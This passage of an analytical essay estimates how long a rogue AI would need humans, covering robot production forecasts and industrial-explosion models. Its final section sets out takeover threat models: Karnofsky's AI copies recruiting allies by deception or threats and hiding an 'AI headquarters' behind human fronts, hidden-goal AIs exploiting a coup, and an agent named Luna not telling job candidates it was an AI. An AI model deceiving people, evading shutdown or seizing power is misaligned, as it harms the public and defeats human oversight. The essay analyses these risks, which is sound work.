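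His stronger objection is that robots wear out. A human body can work for decades and heals when it's cut, while a robot whose elbow motor grinds down every week isn't worth buying. That is a good argument about companies, which can hire a person instead, but it's less decisive for an AI with nobody to hire. Under the repair formula given earlier, if a robot failed after every 168 hours of work and took a robot mechanic 20 hours to fix, the AI would need only about one mechanic for every seven workers. Lee himself says that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down weekly. But the formula only applies if there is a supply of new elbow motors, so the AI would also need a motor factory and everything that supplies it.

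Like AI Impacts, Lee thinks AI might lack workers' tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks stayed, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

Cotra answers that chipmaking is so valuable that companies will train AI on these skills, and that AI may also learn well enough to pick up the job from textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error. ASML reports that its engineers use AI in the field to diagnose machines, which already gives an AI system at least some of the know-how that used to stay in engineers' heads. Lee's thought experiment is a little unfair to an AI that had worked alongside those engineers for years before they disappeared,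 but it is fair to one that hadn't. Trial and error is also slow when each trial takes an expensive machine out of service.

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of most jobs with specialized machines and pay a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot arm or unloading a self-driving truck. These remaining tasks are spread all over the world and need people on site, whether to connect a cable under a building or to do 1% of the work at a mine in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks at around the same time, just as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions together.

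An economic model supports part of Lee's position. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a physical task that the economy can't do without. People go on doing it forever if

α × L > Q

where L is the amount of human labor that the task takes, α is the computing power that it takes to replace one unit of that labor, and Q is the most computing power that will ever exist. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so everything depends on the size of α, which nobody knows for jobs like cable-laying. Better robots and more efficient models lower it. And the model describes a large economy that runs efficiently, while a machine population that had lost its humans could shrink until L was small enough.

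They also disagree about how eager companies will be to replace workers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that a chip factory without workers would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because most routine work there is probably automated already, and replacing the remaining staff might save their salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra replied that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can't keep up with demand from AI companies, so anything that helps it expand is worth a lot. The shortages of memory and packaging in the IEA's reports suggest she is right about the incentive.

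Collier then asked about the thousands of obscure products further up the supply chain, which there may be less reason to automate. Akimitsu's work supports this worry to some extent. A raw material like gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that a change in its price barely matters to the buyer. AI companies would therefore gain little by automating a gallium refinery, though they would care a great deal if the gallium stopped coming. Refineries have their own reasons to cut costs, but they have far less money and urgency than AI companies.

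Cotra thinks a superintelligent system might skip robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she is unwilling to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find something that works, but compares the problem to building a bird. Airplanes outdo birds in many ways, yet nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

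### Tens of millions, or a thousand

A self-sufficient AI needs no people, but even an AI that needed only a few thousand would be in a very different position from today's. Cotra therefore wants forecasts for weaker milestones, at which an AI population needs a million people, then 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000. She also wants to know whether these people must be experts. An AI with enough knowledge might manage with unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions.

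The number matters because it decides how many people an AI would have to control. Nobody can secretly bribe or threaten tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries, and if even a few percent of them stopped work the AI would be in trouble. A thousand people could fit in one compound under armed guard, and some might volunteer. The AI could let everyone else die, or kill them, without losing anything it needed. (A later section looks at whether an AI could really recruit or coerce people.)

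Lee accepts that an AI might be able to direct willing people through earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them, but he doesn't accept that a thousand people would be enough. He first said that such a society would need tens of millions of people, and later that he didn't know whether the number was in the millions, the tens of millions or the hundreds of millions.

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI population running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but nobody has worked out the number in detail. It depends on whom to count, since power plant technicians need farmers, doctors and bus drivers, who in turn need electricity and doctors. It also depends on how many AI systems are to be kept running. An industry that doubles its electricity use by 2030 would need far more people than a single server beside a dam, which could run for its first few years with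 very few.

Suppose that 30 million people do the work of keeping AI running today. If machines took over 99% of the work at every step, 300,000 people would still be needed, and at 99.9%, 30,000 would. But Lee expects companies to expand as they automate. If the industry grew a hundredfold while machines did 99% of the work, it would still employ 30 million people. Those people would be a much weaker safeguard than they appear to be, because an AI willing to let the industry shrink back to its original size would need only 300,000 of them.

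Cotra would like somebody to go through the whole chain, find out how automated TSMC and the power industry already are, and update the count of people needed as it shrinks. Lee would track how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost, and how often they need repair. If robotics advances quickly but hardly anyone is buying humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still have an essential role.

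## How fast could robots build more robots?

Companies made about 14,000 to 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. *Embodied AI*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, estimates that China made 12,800, or about 90% of the total, which implies roughly 14,200 worldwide. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates about 16,000.

Production is rising quickly. Makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a higher figure, perhaps because the two counts use different definitions of a humanoid. TechNode cites a forecast of 60,000 for the whole year. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China alone from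 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

Going by TechNode's figures, robot shipments are doubling about every six months. TechNode cites a forecast of 500,000 for 2030, which would mean growth slowing to one doubling every 16 months.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, nearly 40 for every humanoid made. Around 2 million of the world's industrial robots are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The worldwide stock grew 9% in 2025 and would take eight years to double at that pace.

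The growth in humanoids is weak evidence about the future, because the starting number is tiny and few of the robots do useful work. Denain and Rivière think most buyers want them for research or marketing. MERICS reports that the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. They cost an average of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan in China, while one Chinese brokerage calculates that they would have to cost 160,000 yuan to pay for themselves in two years.

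People and ordinary machines make nearly all of these robots. Production could grow very differently if robots did the work.

### Forethought's three stages

Economists and AI researchers call rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion, a term from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought. Davidson and Hadshar compare it to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. They expect the industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it has trained one, but making millions of humanoid robots will take years, even after somebody designs a perfect one.

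Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive, companies might be three times as well run, and the number of manual workers might double once AI has taken over office jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down.

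This estimate is probably too high for a short period. A builder with perfect instructions still needs bricks and a crane, and doubling the number of builders doesn't double the number of cranes. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the best companies owe part of their advantage to better equipment, which advice can't supply quickly.

In the middle stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. Together they could reproduce their whole network, even if no single robot could copy itself. One factory might make motors, another the machines that wind the motors, and a third the steel for both.

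The last stage is nanotechnology, though Davidson has said that AI might skip the robots and go straight to it.

### Two estimates of one year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for robot factories in two ways. One compares the value of factories and machines with the value of what they produce. US manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials it bought. If all of that value had been new factories and machines, manufacturing would have replaced its whole stock in:

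5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(The note prints both figures in billions, but it must mean trillions, since private companies in the United States own about $27 trillion of plant and equipment. The slip doesn't change the ratio.)

The calculation slightly underestimates growth because new factories would start producing before the two years were up. If companies reinvested continuously, capital would grow at 2.6 / 5.4, or 48% a year, and double in about 1.4 years. But if a tenth of the capital wore out every year, growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

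Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores labor, which makes up about half of the cost. But robots could work around the clock, and very capable AI managers might speed production up by two to four times. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that doubling would take a year or less. Most of the difference between two years and one comes from the AI managers' speedup, which is the least certain part of the estimate.

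The other estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and excellent AI control might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar explain that five months is too short. The $100,000 price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because companies spread that cost over about ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a whole new set of factories, which would make this part of the price about ten times larger. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks, which would cost more. These corrections bring the estimate to one or two years, and cheap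 AI labor in design and management might bring it back to about one year.

Another problem with this method is that the robot's work is worth $240,000 only while human labor is scarce. If there were many robots, their work would be worth much less. They could still build more robots, but we could no longer use human wages to estimate how quickly.

Davidson and Hadshar call *The Industrial Explosion* "a rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The calculation also assumes that people reinvest everything the robots make. In an online forum discussion of the paper, one author acknowledged that people currently consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%, and that doubling would take five times as long if this continued.

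Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up, because companies usually make things more cheaply as they gain experience. They think the number of robots would have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. If this continued, the number of robots would become infinite within six years. Some limit would stop this growth long before then, so such extrapolation is useful for only a few steps.

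### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

The table assumes that companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and that yearly output then doubles at a steady pace.

| Output doubles every | Robots made in 2030 | Total ever made passes 100 million in | Robots in use pass 100 million, if each lasts one year, in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.8 million | 2032 | 2032 |
| year | 800,000 | 2036 | 2037 |
| 2 years | 200,000 | 2045 | 2048 |

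One hundred million robots would be about one for every 80 people. If output doubles every year, the total reaches 102 million in 2036. Half of those robots are made in the final year, so wear hardly matters in the fast cases. Even if every robot broke beyond repair after a year, the fleet would reach 100 million only one year later than it would without wear.

The starting point also matters, especially when doubling is slow. Companies might make robots much faster than this at first by using existing factories and human workers. If they made 3 million humanoids in 2030 and doubled output every two years, the total would pass 100 million in 2037 instead of 2045.

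These numbers say nothing about what the robots can do. A hundred million clumsy humanoids wouldn't amount to a self-sufficient AI.

### Doubling the whole economy

Robots need steel, electricity, roads and chips, so a better estimate has to include the industries that supply these. To make one, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year without inventing anything new.

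*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, sets out the same kind of calculation in detail. An economy that reinvests everything it makes has to satisfy this equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists how much each industry produces in a year. Ax is the materials the industries use up, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out machines and buildings, and gKx is what goes into new ones. K is the amount of capital each industry needs for every dollar of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. The calculation finds the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible.

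With a single industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − A − D) / K. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials (A) and 8 cents of replacement machinery (D) and needs 70 cents of capital (K). The growth rate is then 0.42 / 0.7, or 60% a year, and the doubling time is 0.69 / g, or about 14 months.

The table shows how the doubling time changes as the calculation becomes more realistic, with each row adding to the ones above it.

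| What the calculation includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace the workers, at a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets harder and cleaner energy replaces oil and gas | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Deliveries and construction take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume a share of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

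The cost of robots has little effect on how quickly the economy could double. In the fastest-growing economy, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centers 0.5%, compared with 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's hours would be only about two years. People's choices about consumption matter much more. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to push reinvestment up, because those that reinvested less would fall behind.

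An automated economy couldn't start growing at this pace right away. Machinery is only about 1% of American output, so there wouldn't be enough machine tools to build all the new factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy output as a measure of the whole economy and finds that the economy couldn't double in the first two years after full automation, even if people reinvested as much as they could. With construction delays included, the first doubling would take about four years and the second roughly half as long.

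This gives people some time if the robots belong to a hostile AI, but the AI wouldn't have to convert the whole economy. The same series considers a separate robot economy that people start with a yearly investment and that reinvests everything it makes. If they invested 13% of national output, it would match the existing economy in about five years. If they invested 0.1%, or roughly $30 billion a year in the United States, it would take about 12 years, so cutting the investment by a factor of more than 100 adds only about seven years. The result underestimates the time needed with very small investments, because a single advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion or more and must be finished before it makes any chips.

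Chips are also a weak point in the larger calculation. The model treats the United States as a closed economy that could make everything it needs with the methods in the tables, but the country imports many of its advanced chips and the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued about this. One doubted that extra spending could quickly enlarge such a complicated industry and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings. That seems plausible, because few companies can do each step of chipmaking.

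Binder has a good answer to the objection that some jobs will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. But those workers would have to live near the work and learn how to do it. Retraining millions of office workers to repair chip-printing machines or lay cables could take longer than building the robots.

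Robots could also multiply faster than these estimates suggest. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that current production methods are a poor guide, because companies chose them when labor was expensive. A factory designed for robots could look very different, and in an economy that doubled every year, there would be little reason to build machines that last for decades.

### Gearboxes, magnets and factories

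Denain and Rivière, of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, start from the list of parts a robot needs. They leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, so their estimates describe how fast ordinary companies could expand if demand suddenly became enormous.

Denain and Rivière find that most parts of a humanoid wouldn't limit production. The world already makes about 7 billion cameras a year, along with plenty of batteries, bearings and wiring. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million a year of the type used in heavily loaded joints such as hips, and each robot in Denain and Rivière's design needs six of that type. Current production would therefore allow at most 500,000 of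 these humanoids a year, even if no other industry used the reducers.

Robots with better hands would need more parts. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. The supply of reducers would then limit production of highly dexterous robots sooner than production of simple ones.

Reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly soared. Other parts could then become scarce. MERICS reports that German and Japanese companies supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use to turn a motor's rotation into precise straight-line movement. Sensors that measure the twisting force at a joint would run short if production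 reached about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

Robot motors also need strong magnets, which usually contain rare earths, metals that mostly come from China. *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, as the most limiting of them. Miners have to dig up 50 to 100 tons of other rare earths for every ton of dysprosium. If each humanoid used three kilograms of magnets that were 3% dysprosium, ten million robots would need 900 tons of it. Producing that much would mean mining 45,000 to 90,000 tons of other rare earths, or 12 to 23% of the 390,000 tons of rare earths produced worldwide in 2024. This would be a large expansion of mining, but a possible one. Companies could also use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths but are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure, so the motors would be heavier and the batteries would run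 down sooner.

Building the factories also takes time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think other Chinese factories could take six to nine if cost were no constraint. New factories in Western countries usually take more than two years, though companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 buildings the size of Tesla's Texas factory, some 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, all small numbers for a country the size of China.

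Denain and Rivière also looked at how past emergencies changed production. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but building the industry still took four years. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on first-person-view drones, raising annual growth in worldwide production from 11% to 32%.

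They then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think companies could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might plausibly make 5 to 10 million, but that making more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. In the scenario *AI 2027*, special economic zones are making 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028, but an extremely capable AI manages the work.

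Permits could add to these times, especially for mines and power lines. Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but not stop it, because any country or US state that allowed them would quickly become richer than its neighbors. This argument is strong if people want robots, but weaker if governments come to see a robot economy as a threat, since dozens of huge factories are easy to find and inspect. A rogue AI would have the most trouble at this stage, unless it had persuaded people that the factories belonged to them.

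### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* shows how much growth some forecasters expect even with strict limits. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They also limit how many robots companies can make.

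The economy in *AI 2040* roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to a footnote in the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or one doubling every 16 months.

The input-output model gives a rough check on this. If full automation arrived at the start of the decade, energy output would grow about 27-fold in ten years with plants keeping today's hours, or about 300-fold with plants running day and night. Neither figure includes construction delays. A 200-fold increase is therefore possible in the model only if automation is complete almost immediately and hardly anything goes wrong. The scenario could still be right if AI improves production methods, which the model leaves out.

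One reader argued online that the scenario depends on a chain of assumptions that could fail together. Investors must keep paying for data centers until AI earns enough, shortages of chips and power must not delay construction for years, and robots must become reliable enough to build power plants and mines. Another reader, who had spent a lot of time in industrial plants, thought that researchers underestimate ordinary factory problems. He said that folding sheet metal, for example, is extremely hard for a machine to learn, and that permits and the supply of materials would slow things further.

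The scenario team replied that the economy in their model does run into these bottlenecks, but that they aren't severe enough to prevent such growth. They also think that AI able to automate AI research would soon be able to run capable robots. The robot experiments of late 2026 give this second argument some support, because general-purpose models improved very quickly at controlling robot arms once their other abilities improved. But this doesn't answer the man from the factories, because a robot that can fold sheet metal still has to wait for the sheet metal, the building and the permit.

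### Energy and heat

Energy sets a limit on this growth that cleverness can't entirely remove. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as it took to make, and concluded that solar-powered factories couldn't copy themselves any faster than that. The limit is a little looser, because new panels can help make others as soon as they start running. If panels take one year to produce the energy used to make them, and all their output continuously goes into making more, their number can double in about eight months. That leaves no energy for steel, batteries or robots.

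The payback time depends on current technology. Some small water plants double in a few days using only sunlight for energy, so physics allows much faster growth than silicon panels do. This only helps an AI that can build something as good as a plant.

Davidson and Hadshar use sunlight to estimate how many robots the Earth could hold. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, or some 12,000 for every person alive. They chose sunlight as the limit because generating much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet uninhabitable. The real limit would be lower, since factories and mines need power too.

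### Very small machines

Smaller things can grow faster. A machine with a tenth of the length, width and height has a hundredth of the surface area but a thousandth of the volume, so it can take in materials ten times faster for its weight. Bacterial populations can double in less than an hour, while populations of large animals take years.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast machines might eventually copy themselves. They look for animals with brains, because the machines would have to follow instructions well enough to build everything else in the economy. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, but flies are weak and simple. Rats are stronger and much more intelligent, and their populations take weeks to double. The note originally called this estimate an upper bound on speed. After a reader asked why evolution would have found the fastest possible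 design, one of them agreed that the claim was wrong, since AI might design something faster, or flies might be unable to rebuild an economy at all.

Animals also have advantages over robots. A fly gets nearly everything it needs from rotting fruit and only has to make more flies, while a robot needs parts from dozens of industries.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a different kind of small machine, which would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where the designer wanted. He worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Large numbers of these machines, working in parallel, could make objects with almost every atom in place. Drexler calculated that a factory weighing about a kilogram could make a kilogram of products in about an hour. If it could make its own parts, it could multiply a thousandfold in ten hours, as long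 as people supplied energy and purified chemicals.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that machines couldn't build things atom by atom. To control a chemical reaction, he said, a machine would have to hold many neighboring atoms at once, and there isn't room for that many fingers. He added that the fingers would stick to whatever they were holding, because they are made of atoms too.

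Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grab single atoms. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, add one amino acid at a time, which shows that some kind of precise assembly is possible. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make only the kinds of material found in living things, so they don't show that a machine could build a computer chip or a steel beam.

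Living cells prove that tiny self-copying machines can exist, but not that such machines can make anything a designer wants. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become. Chemists have since built simple molecular machines, and AI has become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory.

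Self-copying machines would also give off heat. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 how quickly they could consume all living matter on Earth. He assumed they would use about 100 million joules for every kilogram they converted. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would take about 20 months. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect.

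A rough calculation gives a similar result. Living things contain around a trillion tons of dry matter. Converting all of it in 20 months, at Freitas's figure for energy per kilogram, would release nearly 4 watts for every square meter of the Earth's surface, about as much extra heating as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Converting it in two months would release heat ten times as fast. Freitas concluded that in every case he examined, people watching for such machines could detect them early.

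This limit offers much less protection against the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, where tiny machines spread through the air and kill people without consuming forests. The machines would need only a very small fraction of the material in Freitas's calculation, so they would produce too little heat for anyone to notice. The main obstacle to that attack would still be designing the machines.

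## Could an AI take control by using people instead of robots?

An AI might get people to do its physical work instead of waiting for robot factories. Software agents already hire people for errands, and in experiments chatbots change people's minds more effectively than professional persuaders. But taking over a country this way would probably require thousands of people to cooperate for years, many without knowing what they were helping, and nobody has shown that an AI could arrange that.

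### An army of remote workers

Karnofsky set out this route in detail in 2022. He assumes that AI systems can do anything a skilled person can do from a computer, that they aren't much smarter than people, and that they cooperate against humanity. He defers the question of why they would do so.

His argument starts with numbers. Training an AI model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first system of this kind could use the same computing power to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second:

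10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

Several hundred million copies of the AI could therefore work for a year each, a workforce equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money by trading or inventing things, and spend it on chips to run more copies.

People could still switch off the servers, so the AI copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without interference. They could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or sincerely promising to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. These allies would rent the buildings and servers in their own names, so the police would see an ordinary business. From there the AIs could make weapons, break into other computer systems and set up manufacturing robots until they could defeat everyone else.

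Karnofsky's plan depends mostly on recruiting people. AIs can copy software and trade shares entirely on computers, but somebody has to sign the lease, install the servers and keep quiet about it. Recruitment also only gets the AIs started, because the plan ends with robots and military equipment. The limits on production therefore matter again unless human workers build most of that hardware.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. That would worry most people, even though the attackers couldn't touch anything on Earth. The comparison works well for what the AIs could learn and earn, but it doesn't show that enough people on Earth would help them.

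One reader replied that an AI takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, so people would have a strong reason to unite once they saw warning signs. Civil wars are different because each side has human supporters who expect to gain. The reader added that humanity has not always united against global problems. Some people might also expect to gain from an AI takeover, particularly if the AI had promised them something.

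### Why rulers need soldiers to agree

Every ruler depends on soldiers, police officers and officials, who carry out orders because they are loyal, afraid or paid. An AI trying to take control of a country might therefore need obedient people more than it needed robots. It could work through a president who trusted its advice or a human figurehead who passed on its instructions, and the existing police force would enforce the orders.

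This plan could fail because people can refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which gives each of them another reason to refuse.

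Forethought's researchers worry, as Kokotajlo and colleagues do, that automation will remove this check. Machines that replaced soldiers might obey a leader's illegal orders, or their developer might secretly make them loyal to somebody else. Someone could also hack them, or quickly build a new force in secret. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. Strikes would lose much of their power if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

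Forethought mainly considers people who use AI to seize power, but it also describes how such a coup could end with the AI in charge. A leader might unknowingly rely on AI systems with hidden goals, and those systems would help with the coup and then take power themselves. If the leader had already replaced the army with machines, there would be no soldiers left to send against the AI systems.

This version of the argument also depends on robots. Even in Ukraine, hardly any machines fight without people, so for now a coup needs soldiers. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is the best protection today, but it will weaken as armies automate. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup.

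### Changing minds and changing behavior

As recently as May 2025, it was unclear whether AI was especially good at persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement.

Newer models are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Participants typically rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional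 canvassers.

Much of this advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. The AI wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI might therefore lose much of its advantage on the phone, where it can't talk much faster than a person.

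The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later. An accomplice would have to stay convinced for much longer than that, but an AI could keep talking to them, which the experiment didn't test.

Getting people to act is a separate problem. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Most of the gain came from people who already supported the cause. The conversations that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that won the most signatures.

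This suggests that an AI recruiter would do better to look for sympathizers than to convert opponents. If one person in 100,000 were willing to help, an AI that talked to 300 million people could find 3,000 helpers. It would also have to avoid alarming the rest, any of whom could report it. Helping a rogue AI could also lead to prison, whereas signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk.

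The closest evidence on lasting influence comes from research on romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with a human and an AI that followed the same instructions, without knowing which was which. They trusted the AI more. At the end, each partner asked them to download and try an app, and *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. Afterwards, participants were very good at telling which partner had been the AI.

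So people may trust a partner even if they could probably tell, when asked, that it was a machine. That would help an AI that couldn't hide what it was, but a week of friendly messages and a harmless app are a very weak test of loyalty.

### Software that hires people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for tasks. According to Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Other requests included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour.

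The site is much smaller than it looks. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found only 303 public tasks on February 20. They think the site's headline number counts every opening, so one request for 500 people counts as 500. Just under a third of the tasks came through channels meant for software, though people may have been responsible for some of these. The median payment was $25.

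Tasks received a median of 29 applications, but little work seems to have gotten done. Requesters had marked only 37 tasks as completed, and 35 of those had no worker recorded. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

RentAHuman is better evidence that an AI could hire people without revealing that it is an AI. The site labeled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all those that used the software channels, so workers couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar judged that about a sixth of the tasks involved abuse, such as fraud. Simple screening rules could have caught these tasks, but the site apparently had none. A human could have written the abusive tasks, so they don't show that an AI wanted to commit fraud.

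### A shop with an AI boss

Andon Labs, the company behind the butter-delivery test, has studied longer working relationships. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the products, posted jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. According to Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that knowing this would make them less likely to take the job.

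Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that after four months, the shop had three employees and had lost $62,000. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. An employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. An AI that has to pay its accomplices would need to do better, though it could probably earn more from software or trading than from selling candles.

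Luna also struggled to enforce rules. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended firing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. People at the company then fired the worker. The company's co-founder said AI agents often fail to act unless prompted.

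The shop shows that people will take orders from an AI for months. But its staff knew who their boss was, and Andon Labs legally employed them and guaranteed their pay, so they had little reason to fear what Luna might do. Nobody has tested whether workers would stay if the orders became suspicious. Forgetfulness is an engineering problem that newer models may well overcome.

People working for an AI would probably notice if it did something strange. Andon Labs also runs an AI-managed café in Stockholm, where the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. The staff found the agent's odd orders funny and kept working, but Willison (2026) describes how the baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them.

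### People talk, quit and need instructions

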